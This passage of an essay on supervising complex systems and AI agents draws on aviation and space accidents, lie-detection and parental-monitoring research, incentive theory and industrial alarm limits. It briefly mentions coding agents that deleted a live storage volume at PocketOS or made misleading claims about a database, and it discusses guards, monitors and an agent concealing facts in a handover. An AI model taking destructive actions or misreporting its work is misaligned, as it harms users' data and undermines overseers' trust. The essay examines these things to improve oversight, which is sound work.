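It was possible to save the aircraft without being told about MCAS, because a different crew had done it the day before. With the same faulty sensor, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. They needed to recognise a symptom, and a correct response was available to them. But their maintenance entry didn't mention the switches or the continuous stall warning, so the next crew didn't get the most useful information anyone had about that aircraft.

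Boeing had expected pilots to start responding within a few seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained why recognising the problem was harder than Boeing had assumed. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault behind it. In the accidents, that fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude.

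Telling crews about MCAS was not enough. Boeing had described the system to airlines by March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. The crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. Flight data indicate that somebody restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

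Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA required the sensor warning on every aircraft, along with new training. It also required changes to the MCAS software, which now compares both sensors, shuts off if they disagree by more than a few degrees, and acts only once each time the nose gets too high. With these changes, a crew has less to notice and more time to notice it.

### What investigators need afterwards

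Some information is worth collecting even though it can't help an operator. NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth. It could not send data during its descent, and nobody heard from it again. Radio signals took more than ten minutes to travel between the two planets, so engineers could not have corrected anything during the five-and-a-half-minute descent, but they needed the data for the next lander.

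*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) is by the JPL Special Review Board. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed the board. To control costs, the project had decided to pay only for things that directly helped the spacecraft land safely, so it did not pay for descent data. The board considered the decision justifiable for the project but not for the Mars programme, which had more landers to fly.

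Investigators worked out a probable cause anyway. A sensor in each of the three legs was supposed to detect touchdown and shut off the engines. Ground tests on similar hardware showed that the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could produce a false touchdown signal. The software should have discarded this signal but kept it. When the software began to act on the sensors at an altitude of 40 metres, it would have shut off the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4.

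The board had little doubt about this explanation, but no flight data to confirm it. It examined 33 possible failures and judged seven plausible, including a bad landing site and a parachute draped over the lander. The chairman of a separate review testified that without descent data, nobody can know how far through the landing sequence the spacecraft got (SpaceNews, *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*). Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) quotes an investigation that called the omission "a major mistake". With several explanations still open, the board gave the team building the next lander 23 recommendations, the most important of which was to add communication during descent.

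Even a small amount of data can help diagnose a failure. When NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers landed in 2004, they reported their progress directly to Earth with simple radio tones, choosing one of 256 about every ten seconds. That is eight bits per tone, or less than one bit per second. The tones couldn't have explained a subtle software fault, but they could have shown which step of the landing had failed.

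Flight recorders for airliners have come to store more data for similar reasons. The first US requirement, in the late 1950s, covered five parameters: time, altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration. Two crashes of older Boeing 737s showed that investigators needed more. When United Airlines Flight 585 crashed in 1991, its recorder stored only five parameters, including radio use, and the NTSB closed its first investigation without finding the cause. USAir Flight 427 crashed in 1994 with a recorder that stored more, but neither aircraft had recorded the position of the rudder or the pilots' pedals. The NTSB needed more than four years to conclude that the rudder on Flight 427 had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command, and it revised its finding on Flight 585 in 2001.

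In 1997 the FAA expanded the list to as many as 88 parameters for newly built airliners, with the full set required from 2002. The list includes both the pilots' control inputs and the resulting movements of the control surfaces, so investigators can compare a command with its result, which operators at Three Mile Island could not do from the valve light. In 2008 the FAA added three parameters for the 737's rudder system, which apply only to that aircraft.

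How long a record lasts also matters. The US raised the required length of cockpit voice recordings from 30 minutes to two hours, and in 2024 Congress called for 25 hours, because recorders kept overwriting the relevant sound before anyone could save it.

Pilots don't watch these 88 parameters in flight. A record for investigators can be much larger than a live display, since investigators have months to study it and can bring in specialists. The record must be hard to alter, though, and someone must decide to keep it before knowing what will go wrong. At Three Mile Island, much of the useful data came from a recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had fitted temporarily for start-up and never removed. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical computing, say that engineers may need to treat logging itself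 as a critical function. Their example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose failures were very hard to demonstrate conclusively.

### Accidents as faulty models

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a general account of such failures in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Every controller, whether a person or a computer, works from a model of the process it controls, including its current state, how its parts affect each other and how it can change. Feedback keeps the model up to date. Many accidents happen when the model no longer matches the process, so the controller does something that would have been right if the model were correct. It may take a harmful action, omit a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop at the wrong time.

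A person who supervises automation needs mental models of both the process and the automation. The Boeing 737 MAX pilots knew a lot about flying but had no mental model of MCAS.

| Controller | Model | Actual situation | Feedback that was missing or unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at Three Mile Island | Valve closed, core covered | Valve open, core losing water | Valve position, water level in the vessel |
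| MCAS on Flight 610 | Nose dangerously high | False sensor reading | Comparison with the other sensor |
| Pilots of Flight 610 | No such automatic system on board | MCAS moving the stabiliser | Description of MCAS, sensor warning |
| Mars Polar Lander's software (probable) | Lander on the ground | Lander 40 metres up | A check that the touchdown signal was current |

Leveson's account is more useful than the good regulator theorem for deciding what to measure. An engineer can take each unsafe action, ask what false belief would make it look reasonable, and then ask what feedback would correct that belief in time. The account is less useful for explaining accidents, because in hindsight almost any wrong decision can be described as the product of a wrong model. It also does not specify how much feedback is enough. Engineers still have to find out which facts separate a safe action from an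 unsafe one, and that is most of the work.

### Do reliable organisations talk more?

Some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, and called them high-reliability organisations. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick offered an explanation for their low accident rates in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987).

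Weick started from Ashby's law of requisite variety. A complicated system can get into more states than any one person can recognise, but a team whose members notice different things can recognise more of them if they tell each other what they notice. Weick argued that face-to-face conversation conveys more than a form or a column of figures, because a colleague can hear doubt in someone's voice and ask about it. He also thought that stories about past near-misses could partly replace trial and error, which is too dangerous for these organisations.

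The accident record shows more clearly that operators need to hear about problems at other plants than that they need more detailed information about their own. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as the one at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone blocked the leak after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, and one of the manufacturer's engineers wrote a memo about what might happen at full power. But nobody told other plants what operators should do, although a short written notice would have been enough.

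The evidence for Weick's stronger claim is suggestive at best. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and described how they worked, but didn't compare them with matched organisations that had failed, so they couldn't show that rich communication explained the good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found dangerous near-misses in the US nuclear weapons command, which looked highly reliable from outside. Leveson and colleagues later objected that the organisations in the original studies mostly ran well-understood technology, and that reliability and safety are different properties.

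Hospitals provide some quantitative evidence. For *The Safety Organizing Scale* (2007), Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units about habits such as discussing mistakes and each other's skills. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. But the study was observational and counted reported errors. It also measured several habits together, so it can't isolate the effect of communication.

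### Understanding the design first

Aviation's safety record depends less on what pilots can see than this history of accidents might suggest. Engineers achieve most of the reliability before the aircraft enters service. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that they have to, because the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate in practice by testing alone. A catastrophic failure should not occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type, which means no more than about one failure per billion flight hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. Demonstrating the required rate by testing alone would therefore take roughly a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century.

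Engineers therefore examine the design and its construction until they have good reason to think that few or no faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no relevant faults, a failure-free test justifies expecting about ten times as many failure-free hours as the test lasted. A new aircraft type might need assurance for 100,000 hours in its first year, which would then take only about 10,000 hours of testing. Experience in service supports assurance for the following years. Monitoring helps, because each reported incident can reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but it doesn't replace engineers' original understanding of the design.

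People's understanding of a system can also fail. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) claims that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to implement the safety specification correctly, and that the mistakes came earlier, when people decided what the system had to be safe against. It calls the 737 MAX a typical but egregious case, because nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. Mars Polar Lander failed even though a team of more than 50 senior engineers had listed a false touchdown signal as a possible failure before the landing. The contractor's description of the software had reassured them, but the software did not behave as described, and nobody had tested the touchdown sensing with the lander in its flight configuration.

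### Guards around parts that nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think that engineers can currently understand a neural network well enough for this kind of assurance. Training produces its behaviour from a limited set of examples, and its internal workings are opaque. They propose putting simpler components, called guards, around the AI. A guard checks what the AI is about to do and stops it if the action would take the system outside conditions that engineers know to be safe. This works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The overall system can then be highly dependable even if the AI is not, because the assurance depends on the guard.

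A guard may need little information. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to judge the state of a reactor core, just as temperature, pulse and breathing rate reveal much about an animal's health. But these measurements are useful only because physicists know how they relate to the core. The pressurizer level was also a convenient outside measurement, but it misled operators once the plant left the conditions in which the level tracked the water over the core.

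For the coding agent, a guard could be a short program at the hosting provider that delays the deletion of any live volume for a day. It would need a list of live volumes but no information about the agent's reasons for deleting one. Engineers could test it thoroughly. Other harms are harder to guard against. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which itself requires AI, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards that use different methods and end in conventional components. A guard also needs a definition of the harm it should prevent.

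That requirement is central to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by Steven Byrnes. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that could match capable people at work as open-ended as founding a company. Byrnes wrote the essay in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. Byrnes was not a reliability engineer, but before turning to AI safety he worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

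He describes such teams as knowing exactly what a device must do and in what conditions. They have models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They collect large amounts of test data to compare with those models, because a device that passes for the wrong reason may fail later. He argues that this approach can't be applied directly to an AI that founds and runs an innovative company. Nobody could write down in advance what it should do each day, because its value would come from inventing things nobody has thought of.

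Byrnes nevertheless thinks that the practices are the minimum such a system would need. Safe tests can't reproduce a world in which many powerful AI systems act on their own, and the first failure there might be irreversible. Only a deep understanding of the system could justify predictions about untested conditions. He suggests that engineers might specify an AI's motives instead of its individual actions, but says he doesn't know how.

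Some readers who replied to the essay questioned how broadly Byrnes's conclusion applies. One said that ordinary reliability work could still make narrower tasks much safer. Byrnes answered that a car which almost never fails on a warm, dry track may fail badly in cold rain. Another reader brought up Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, without having to describe everything the system should do.

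Byrnes anticipated part of that reply. He argues that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of literal prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow their spirit. His objection is weaker against a guard outside the AI, which doesn't depend on the AI's willingness to comply, but only where someone can define the harm precisely. The three engineers can define the deletion of a live volume in a few lines of code, but they have no comparable test for whether the agent is trying to mislead them.

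## How do people supervise one another without access to each other's thoughts?

Parents, managers and senior doctors supervise people without a dependable test for whether someone is misleading them. Psychologists have measured how much people can tell about one another from the outside, and it is less than most people assume.

### Telling lies from truths

In a standard lie-detection experiment, volunteers watch or hear short statements by strangers, half of them lies, and judge which are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of these experiments, with 24,483 judges. The judges had no special training or equipment, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%.

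The judges also leaned toward believing what they were told. They accepted 61% of the true statements but caught only 47% of the lies. As monitors, they would have a false-alarm rate of 39%. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie, as might be the case in an honest workplace, they would flag about 80 true statements for every lie they caught.

The 2,842 judges whose jobs supposedly made them good at spotting lies did no better than the rest. Having seen the speaker before raised accuracy slightly, from 52% to 56%, in experiments that tested this directly.

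People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as fidgeting, or because liars give few usable signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared these explanations in a series of meta-analyses and mainly supported the second. Judges used the available signs fairly sensibly, but had few to use. Their impressions of the speaker also interfered with their judgments. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which judges believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not.

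In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) tested whether people judge honesty better without the picture, when they have to concentrate on the words. The 246 participants each judged eight statements as video, sound or text, and the format made no detectable difference. Across all three formats, they judged 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies correctly, slightly worse overall than guessing. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that investigators would gain more from asking questions that draw out details they can check against independent evidence. Lemkin tested the Replit agent's claim about his database in much the same way.

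### Guessing what somebody is thinking

Managers look for lies less often than they try to find out whether a new employee has understood the job or is keeping quiet about doubts. William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, developed a way to score how well people guess what someone else is thinking or feeling. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Then each watches again, stopping where the other person stopped, and guesses what the other wrote. Raters compare the guesses with the originals and convert the matches into a score from 0 to 100, which Ickes calls empathic accuracy.

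In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes put the average accuracy score at about 20 for strangers and 30 for close friends, with married couples scoring the same as friends or slightly higher. Someone who knows only the general theme of the conversation and relies on stereotypes scores about 5, and hardly anyone scores above 60. These are round numbers from an interview, but *Mind-Reading Accuracy in Intimate Relationships* (Thomas and Fletcher, 2003), which compared 50 dating couples with the couples' friends and with strangers, also found that people guessed more accurately the better they knew someone.

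Friends seem to infer each other's thoughts better than strangers do mostly because of what they already know about each other. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 experiment in which male friends outscored male strangers, and neither similar personalities nor livelier conversation explained the gap. The friends did better mainly when the other man was thinking about something that had happened elsewhere, because they knew enough about his life to guess what it was.

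Familiarity also makes people overconfident. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told the University of Chicago Magazine that married couples in his experiments predicted each other's thoughts slightly better than chance but believed they did much better.

Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, looked at which channel carries information about a person's thoughts and feelings. They showed 197 students 16 conversation clips, each about half a minute long, as full video, sound alone, a transcript or silent video. The table gives the scores of students given the usual instruction to guess both thoughts and feelings, next to Bond and DePaulo's pooled lie-detection results.

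| What judges received | Lies and truths judged correctly | Thoughts and feelings guessed (score out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 4.2 |
| Transcript | no pooled figure | 6.1 |
| Sound | 53.0% | 8.9 |
| Video with sound | 54.0% | 9.1 |

Video added almost nothing for people who could already hear the conversation. In the few experiments that directly compared transcripts with the other formats, readers detected lies better than viewers of silent video and about as well as listeners. Hearing the voice did help people infer thoughts and feelings, and listeners clearly outscored readers on that task. But most of the usable information was in the words, which are also what a speaker controls best.

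One weakness of the method, which matters for AI too, is that nobody has an independent measurement of the thought itself. Guesses can be scored only against the person's own account, written after watching the recording. Hall and Schmid Mast acknowledge that people may partly reconstruct their thoughts from hearing themselves talk, which would exaggerate the value of words.

### How parents find out

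If people read each other this badly, supervisors must get most of their knowledge some other way. Most studies linking parental supervision to teenagers' behavior measured what parents knew, not what they did to find out, as Racz and McMahon (2011) point out in a review. The studies found that teenagers got into less trouble when their parents knew where they were and with whom. Researchers long assumed that these parents knew because they kept track of their children, so the standard advice was to keep closer track.

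In *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000), Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents about three ways parents might learn what their children were doing. Parents could question the child, the child's friends or the friends' parents. They could set rules, such as requiring the child to ask before going out. Or the child could tell them things without being asked. Most of the parents' knowledge came from what children volunteered, and this was also the source most closely linked to staying out of trouble with the police. In a companion study of 1,186 teenagers, parents' control was associated with good adjustment only after the researchers accounted for how controlled the children felt.

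A survey taken at one time can't show whether teenagers' silence is a cause or a result of delinquency, because teenagers who steal cars have more to hide and presumably tell their parents less. Kerr, Stattin and William Burk therefore followed 938 pupils and their parents for two years and published the results in 2010. What the pupils disclosed at the start predicted both what their parents knew later and changes in delinquency. Parents' questions and rules predicted neither.

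Other researchers objected that this understates parents' influence. In a study of American high-school students, Anne Fletcher, Laurence Steinberg and Meeshay Williams-Wheeler (2004) found that firmer parental control was associated with less delinquency and drug use, even after accounting for how much the parents knew. Robert Laird and colleagues (2010) found that questioning was linked to less antisocial behaviour among teenagers who spent a lot of time unsupervised and doubted that their parents had a right to set rules. Whether children talk to their parents also depends partly on the parents, for instance on how they react to bad news.

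The disagreement leaves the main finding largely intact: parents who know a lot mostly know it because the child chose to tell them. This is worrying for any overseer, because information that depends on the goodwill of the person being supervised is likely to be missing in the cases where the supervisor needs it most.

### Hospital teams that report their errors

As a Harvard doctoral student in the 1990s, Amy Edmondson encountered a related problem when she studied medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and closer teamwork to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. The highest rate among the units was roughly ten times the lowest.

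Edmondson suspected that the good teams were more willing to talk about their errors, so more of those errors were detected. She sent a research assistant, who knew neither the error rates nor her hypothesis, to observe the units and interview the staff. He ranked the units by openness, and his ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In the least open units, nurses described being blamed or humiliated for mistakes. The study, published in 1996, covers only eight units and can't establish how many errors each unit actually made. Later research on psychological safety, Edmondson's term for the shared belief that a team member can speak up without being punished, has supported the link between openness and reporting.

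A count of reported problems depends on both how many problems occur and what share of them people report. If a unit makes 100 errors and reports 20, then makes 120 and reports 10 under a new manager, its reported errors halve even though it made more errors. Software companies that compare incident counts between coding agents face the same difficulty, particularly if they learn of most incidents from the agents' own messages.

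### What closer watching does

A supervisor who doubts what people volunteer can watch them more closely. The organisational researcher Ethan Bernstein tested the effects of close observation at a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see every production line across an open floor. He first had students take jobs on the lines without telling the other workers about the research. The students learned that workers had found faster ways to do the job, but hid them by going back to the official method whenever a manager came near. Explaining an unapproved improvement took more time than hiding it.

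Bernstein then had curtains put around four randomly chosen lines. Managers could no longer watch those workers, but they still had counts of finished phones and defects. Over the following months, the four lines' output rose by 10 to 15% compared with the others. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), he attributes the gain to fewer interruptions and to workers trying out improvements openly among themselves. The sample was small, and the curtains may also have made the teams feel closer. The hidden shortcuts were good ones, but the same privacy would have protected a team that skipped a safety check, unless the check showed up in the defect count.

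More studies cover electronic monitoring, in which software logs calls, keystrokes, screens or locations. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples, totalling 23,461 workers, and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but some evidence that it increases stress. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) analysed 70 samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress. They also found a small positive correlation with counterproductive behaviour at work.

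Some uses of monitoring can work well even when the average effect is zero. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by waiters. Detected theft fell by about 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because the waiters put more effort into selling. The software looked for one defined kind of wrongdoing in records the restaurants already kept. General surveillance of how people work has had much weaker results.

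In medicine, Kathleen Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial of closer supervision at Massachusetts General Hospital. Twenty-two senior physicians alternated between joining the junior doctors' daily rounds of patients already in the hospital and staying away from those rounds but remaining available. Over 5,772 patient-days, the teams made 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days with the senior physician present and 107.6 without. That is about 15% fewer, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.21), so the trial neither demonstrates a benefit nor rules one out.

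In a trial, the most junior doctors spoke for 55 minutes per session when the senior physician was there, compared with 64 minutes otherwise. The senior physicians thought the care was better when they attended. These physicians may have gained a clearer view of the patients while learning less about what their juniors understood, though the trial did not measure that.

### A short list of facts

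Another group of hospitals changed what doctors told each other and left the amount of watching alone. At the end of a shift, a doctor hands over patients to a colleague who may never have met them. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a standard format for these conversations at nine hospitals that train paediatricians. The format, I-PASS, has five parts:

- how ill the patient is
- a summary of the case
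- a list of things to do
- what might go wrong, and what to do if it does
- the receiving doctor's own restatement of all this.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, while harm that staff could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers were the cause. Handover conversations still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

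The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the researchers compared each hospital with itself before and after the change, and errors might have been falling anyway. The hospitals also introduced training, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign along with the list, so it is unknown how much the list contributed. Three of the nine hospitals showed no significant improvement.

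Only the first two parts of the doctors' handoff list describe the patient's present state. The others cover what the next doctor should do, what to expect, and a restatement to check that the next doctor has understood. An engineer who takes over a coding agent's half-finished job needs much the same information: what the agent has changed, what remains, what could break, and how to confirm that the summary is right. The restatement works between doctors because both want the patient to recover, but an agent that wanted to conceal something could fill in every part of the list and still leave it out.

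### Which signals are worth having

Economists have studied a simplified version of supervision in which a principal, such as an employer or client, hires an agent (here, a person) whose effort the principal can't see. The principal rewards the agent based on whatever signals are available. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) exactly when an additional signal is worth using.

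Suppose a client hires a contractor to repair a booking system by Friday. In 20% of weeks the hosting provider is down, which makes the job late whatever the contractor does. In the other weeks, a careful contractor is late 10% of the time and a careless one is late 50% of the time.

| What the client sees | Probability if careful | Probability if careless |
|---|---|---|
| Late, provider down | 20% | 20% |
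| Late, provider working | 8% | 40% |
| Late, either way | 28% | 60% |

Suppose a client initially thinks a contractor is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the client knows only that the job was late, they should put the chance of carelessness at 60/88, or 68%. This rises to 83% if they learn that the provider was working, and returns to 50% if they learn that it was down, because the delay is then no evidence about the contractor. The outage record helps the client interpret the delay even though the contractor has no influence over outages, while a second clock recording the same finishing time would not help.

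Holmström's informativeness principle states this in general. Let x be the signals the principal already has, y the new one and a the agent's effort. The new signal is worthless if the probability of seeing both can be written as

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) · h(x | a),

so that effort enters only through x. Otherwise, a contract that uses y can do better. (In Holmström's model the client can already predict how hard the contractor will work under a given contract. The signals serve to make the work worth the contractor's while, but they do so by the same arithmetic.) The gain comes from risk. A contractor who loses money because of outages will ask for higher pay to make up for it, and a client who can see the outages need not impose that loss.

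An overseer can use the principle to test whether a proposed measurement adds information about the agent's conduct beyond what existing measurements provide. But the principle leaves out the time and money needed to collect and read signals, and it shows only that an informative signal has some value, which may be tiny. The principal must also know the probabilities. And rewarding the measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, as Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991.

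### Seeing the action but not the result

More information can also leave the principal worse off. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), Andrea Prat considers an expert who wants to look capable, and distinguishes between a principal who sees the expert's actions and one who sees their results.

Suppose consultants must recommend whether to repair or replace failing servers, and repair is the right choice in 80% of cases. Four in five consultants are able and always diagnose the fault correctly. The others' diagnoses are no better than a coin toss, and no consultant knows which kind he is. If they all recommend what their diagnosis indicates, 90% of the advice is right.

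Now suppose the client won't find out for years whether the recommendation was correct. Able consultants recommend replacement in 20% of cases and the others in 50%, so a client who hears "replace" should lower the estimated chance that the consultant is able from 80% to 62%. A client who hears "repair" should raise it to 86%. A consultant who cares about his reputation will therefore say "repair" even when he thinks replacement is needed. Once every consultant does so, only 80% of the advice is right and the client learns nothing from it.

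If the client sees only the outcome, the consultant's incentive reverses. The client puts the chance that the consultant is able at 89% after a correct recommendation and at zero after a wrong one. When the diagnosis indicates replacement, following it is right 69% of the time and ignoring it is right 31% of the time, so the consultant follows it. In this example, the consultant also follows it if the client promptly sees both the advice and the outcome. The harm comes from judging the advice before the result is known, so Prat's analysis can favour keeping advice confidential until its consequences are visible.

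The result depends on experts caring mainly about their reputations and on the principal being able to wait safely for the outcome, which is not the case for a command that deletes live data. Still, the example shows that watching people's choices can change those choices in a way that removes the information the watcher wanted, even if nobody lies. Developers who score AI systems on how their behaviour looks may produce a similar effect during training.

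### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People can supervise one another with little access to each other's thoughts partly because they share a psychology. A manager who wonders why an employee went quiet can ask herself what would make her do the same. Such guesses are often wrong, but they start from needs and fears that people have in common. A language model learned from human writing, so it can produce the words a contrite employee would use, as the agent at PocketOS did. No one knows whether anything behind those words works as it would in a contrite employee. A model can also fail in ways people don't expect. Someone skilled enough to repair a booking system would rarely guess whether a storage volume held customer data instead of checking, so colleagues wouldn't think to look for that mistake.

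Findings about disclosure among people also may not apply to AI systems. Children and nurses speak up when they trust the listener and keep quiet when they fear the consequences, and parents and hospitals can influence both. Some AI systems report their own misconduct, as OpenAI's long-running model did in one case, but research on Swedish teenagers gives no reason to expect a model to disclose more when treated kindly or less when treated with suspicion. The objections to surveillance don't automatically apply either, because much of the harm that monitoring does to workers comes from stress and resentment, and nobody has shown that software agents respond to logging in that way. The workers Bernstein studied are a more relevant warning. They bore no ill will but hid their methods because being watched interfered with their work.

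Reputation also works differently for AI models. A consultant protects his reputation because he expects to need it next year. A model has such a reason only if its training gave it something like concern for its future. But thousands of customers may run copies of the same model, so a failure at one company is evidence about every copy, and developers can accumulate a track record far faster than any employee could. That record loses some of its value whenever the developer releases a new version. The copies also share weaknesses, so a second copy's check on the first is less independent than a colleague's check on a person's work.

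Most employees know that they can lose their jobs, be sued or go to prison for misconduct. Holmström's contracts work only if the agent wants the money. Courts can penalise the company that builds or uses an AI system, which gives its managers a reason to be careful, but the threat affects the system only through what those managers do to it.

The most practical difference between people and AI systems may be speed. A senior physician can supervise through daily rounds because a junior doctor makes a limited number of decisions between rounds, and most of them leave time for correction. Parents can learn on Sunday what happened on Friday night. A coding agent may leave no time for correction, as the deletion at PocketOS showed. Supervision through later conversation, gradual trust and occasional spot checks depends on most mistakes still being small when somebody notices them.

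Overseers of AI can monitor a system in ways that no manager can monitor an employee, such as logging every command or measuring activations. People would refuse to work under such monitoring, and in many countries the law would support them.

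## How much information can overseers use?

A company can log every command its agents run, but somebody still has to read the log. Process plants had the same problem decades ago, when computers made it cheap to attach an alarm to almost every valve and pump. Their engineers have since estimated roughly how many alarms one operator can handle.

### Alarm floods

Too many alarms overwhelmed the crew at Three Mile Island. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognised this danger at the design stage, but the President's Commission found that nobody had resolved it. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. An alarm that stays lit whatever the plant is doing carries no information and makes a new one harder to notice.

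On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A lightning storm had upset the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to keep it running. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two of them faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most of the alarms had the same high priority, so the ranking didn't help them choose which to deal with first. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concludes that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The operators also had no screen that gave an overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, the opposite of the indicator light's error at Three Mile Island.

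In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, a set of guidelines on alarm rates. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the guidelines set a goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation; two are manageable, and five are probably too many. In the first ten minutes after something goes wrong, an operator can manage up to ten alarms, and more than twenty are hard to cope with. The Milford Haven operators were receiving alarms at about twelve times that rate.

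The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the guidelines with typical practice at the time:

| | EEMUA guideline | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Alarms permanently lit | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

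Some plants did much better than these averages. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), an industry study of 37 operator consoles, found that about a third met the goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter had one to two.

The guidelines have changed little since. EEMUA published a fourth edition of *Alarm Systems* in 2024, and the main American standard, ISA-18.2, uses similar figures. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on both, defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. These thresholds are based largely on industrial experience and shouldn't be taken as the limit of human attention.

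They still give the three engineers something to compare their workload with. If their coding agent runs 400 commands in a four-hour morning and asks permission for each, they get a request every 36 seconds, or about 17 every ten minutes. The EEMUA goal would allow fewer than 24 requests in that time. At the rates Anthropic measured on ordinary commands, its quick filter would stop about 34 of the 400, and the quick and slow checks together would stop one or two. Even 24 may be too many for people who have other work to do, whereas a plant operator's main job is to watch the plant.

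Plants reduce alarm rates mostly by removing alarms. Engineers review the list and delete or combine alarms that require no response from the operator. They also look for alarms that go off repeatedly, because a single faulty sensor can produce hundreds a day. A typical rule, given in Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, is to act when the ten most frequent alarms account for more than 20% of the total.

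### Telling the operator more

Other studies vary how much information an automated system shows its operator about itself, rather than the number of alarms. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the widely used situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. It follows the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is there, understand what it means and predict what comes next.

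| Level | What the operator learns | What a coding agent might report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goal, status and plan | It will delete a storage volume to clear a login error |
| 2 | Reasons for the plan | The volume appears to belong to the test environment |
| 3 | Expected result and uncertainty | The test version should restart, but the agent has not checked whether anything else uses the volume |

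In this invented case, only the last line would have alerted someone at PocketOS.

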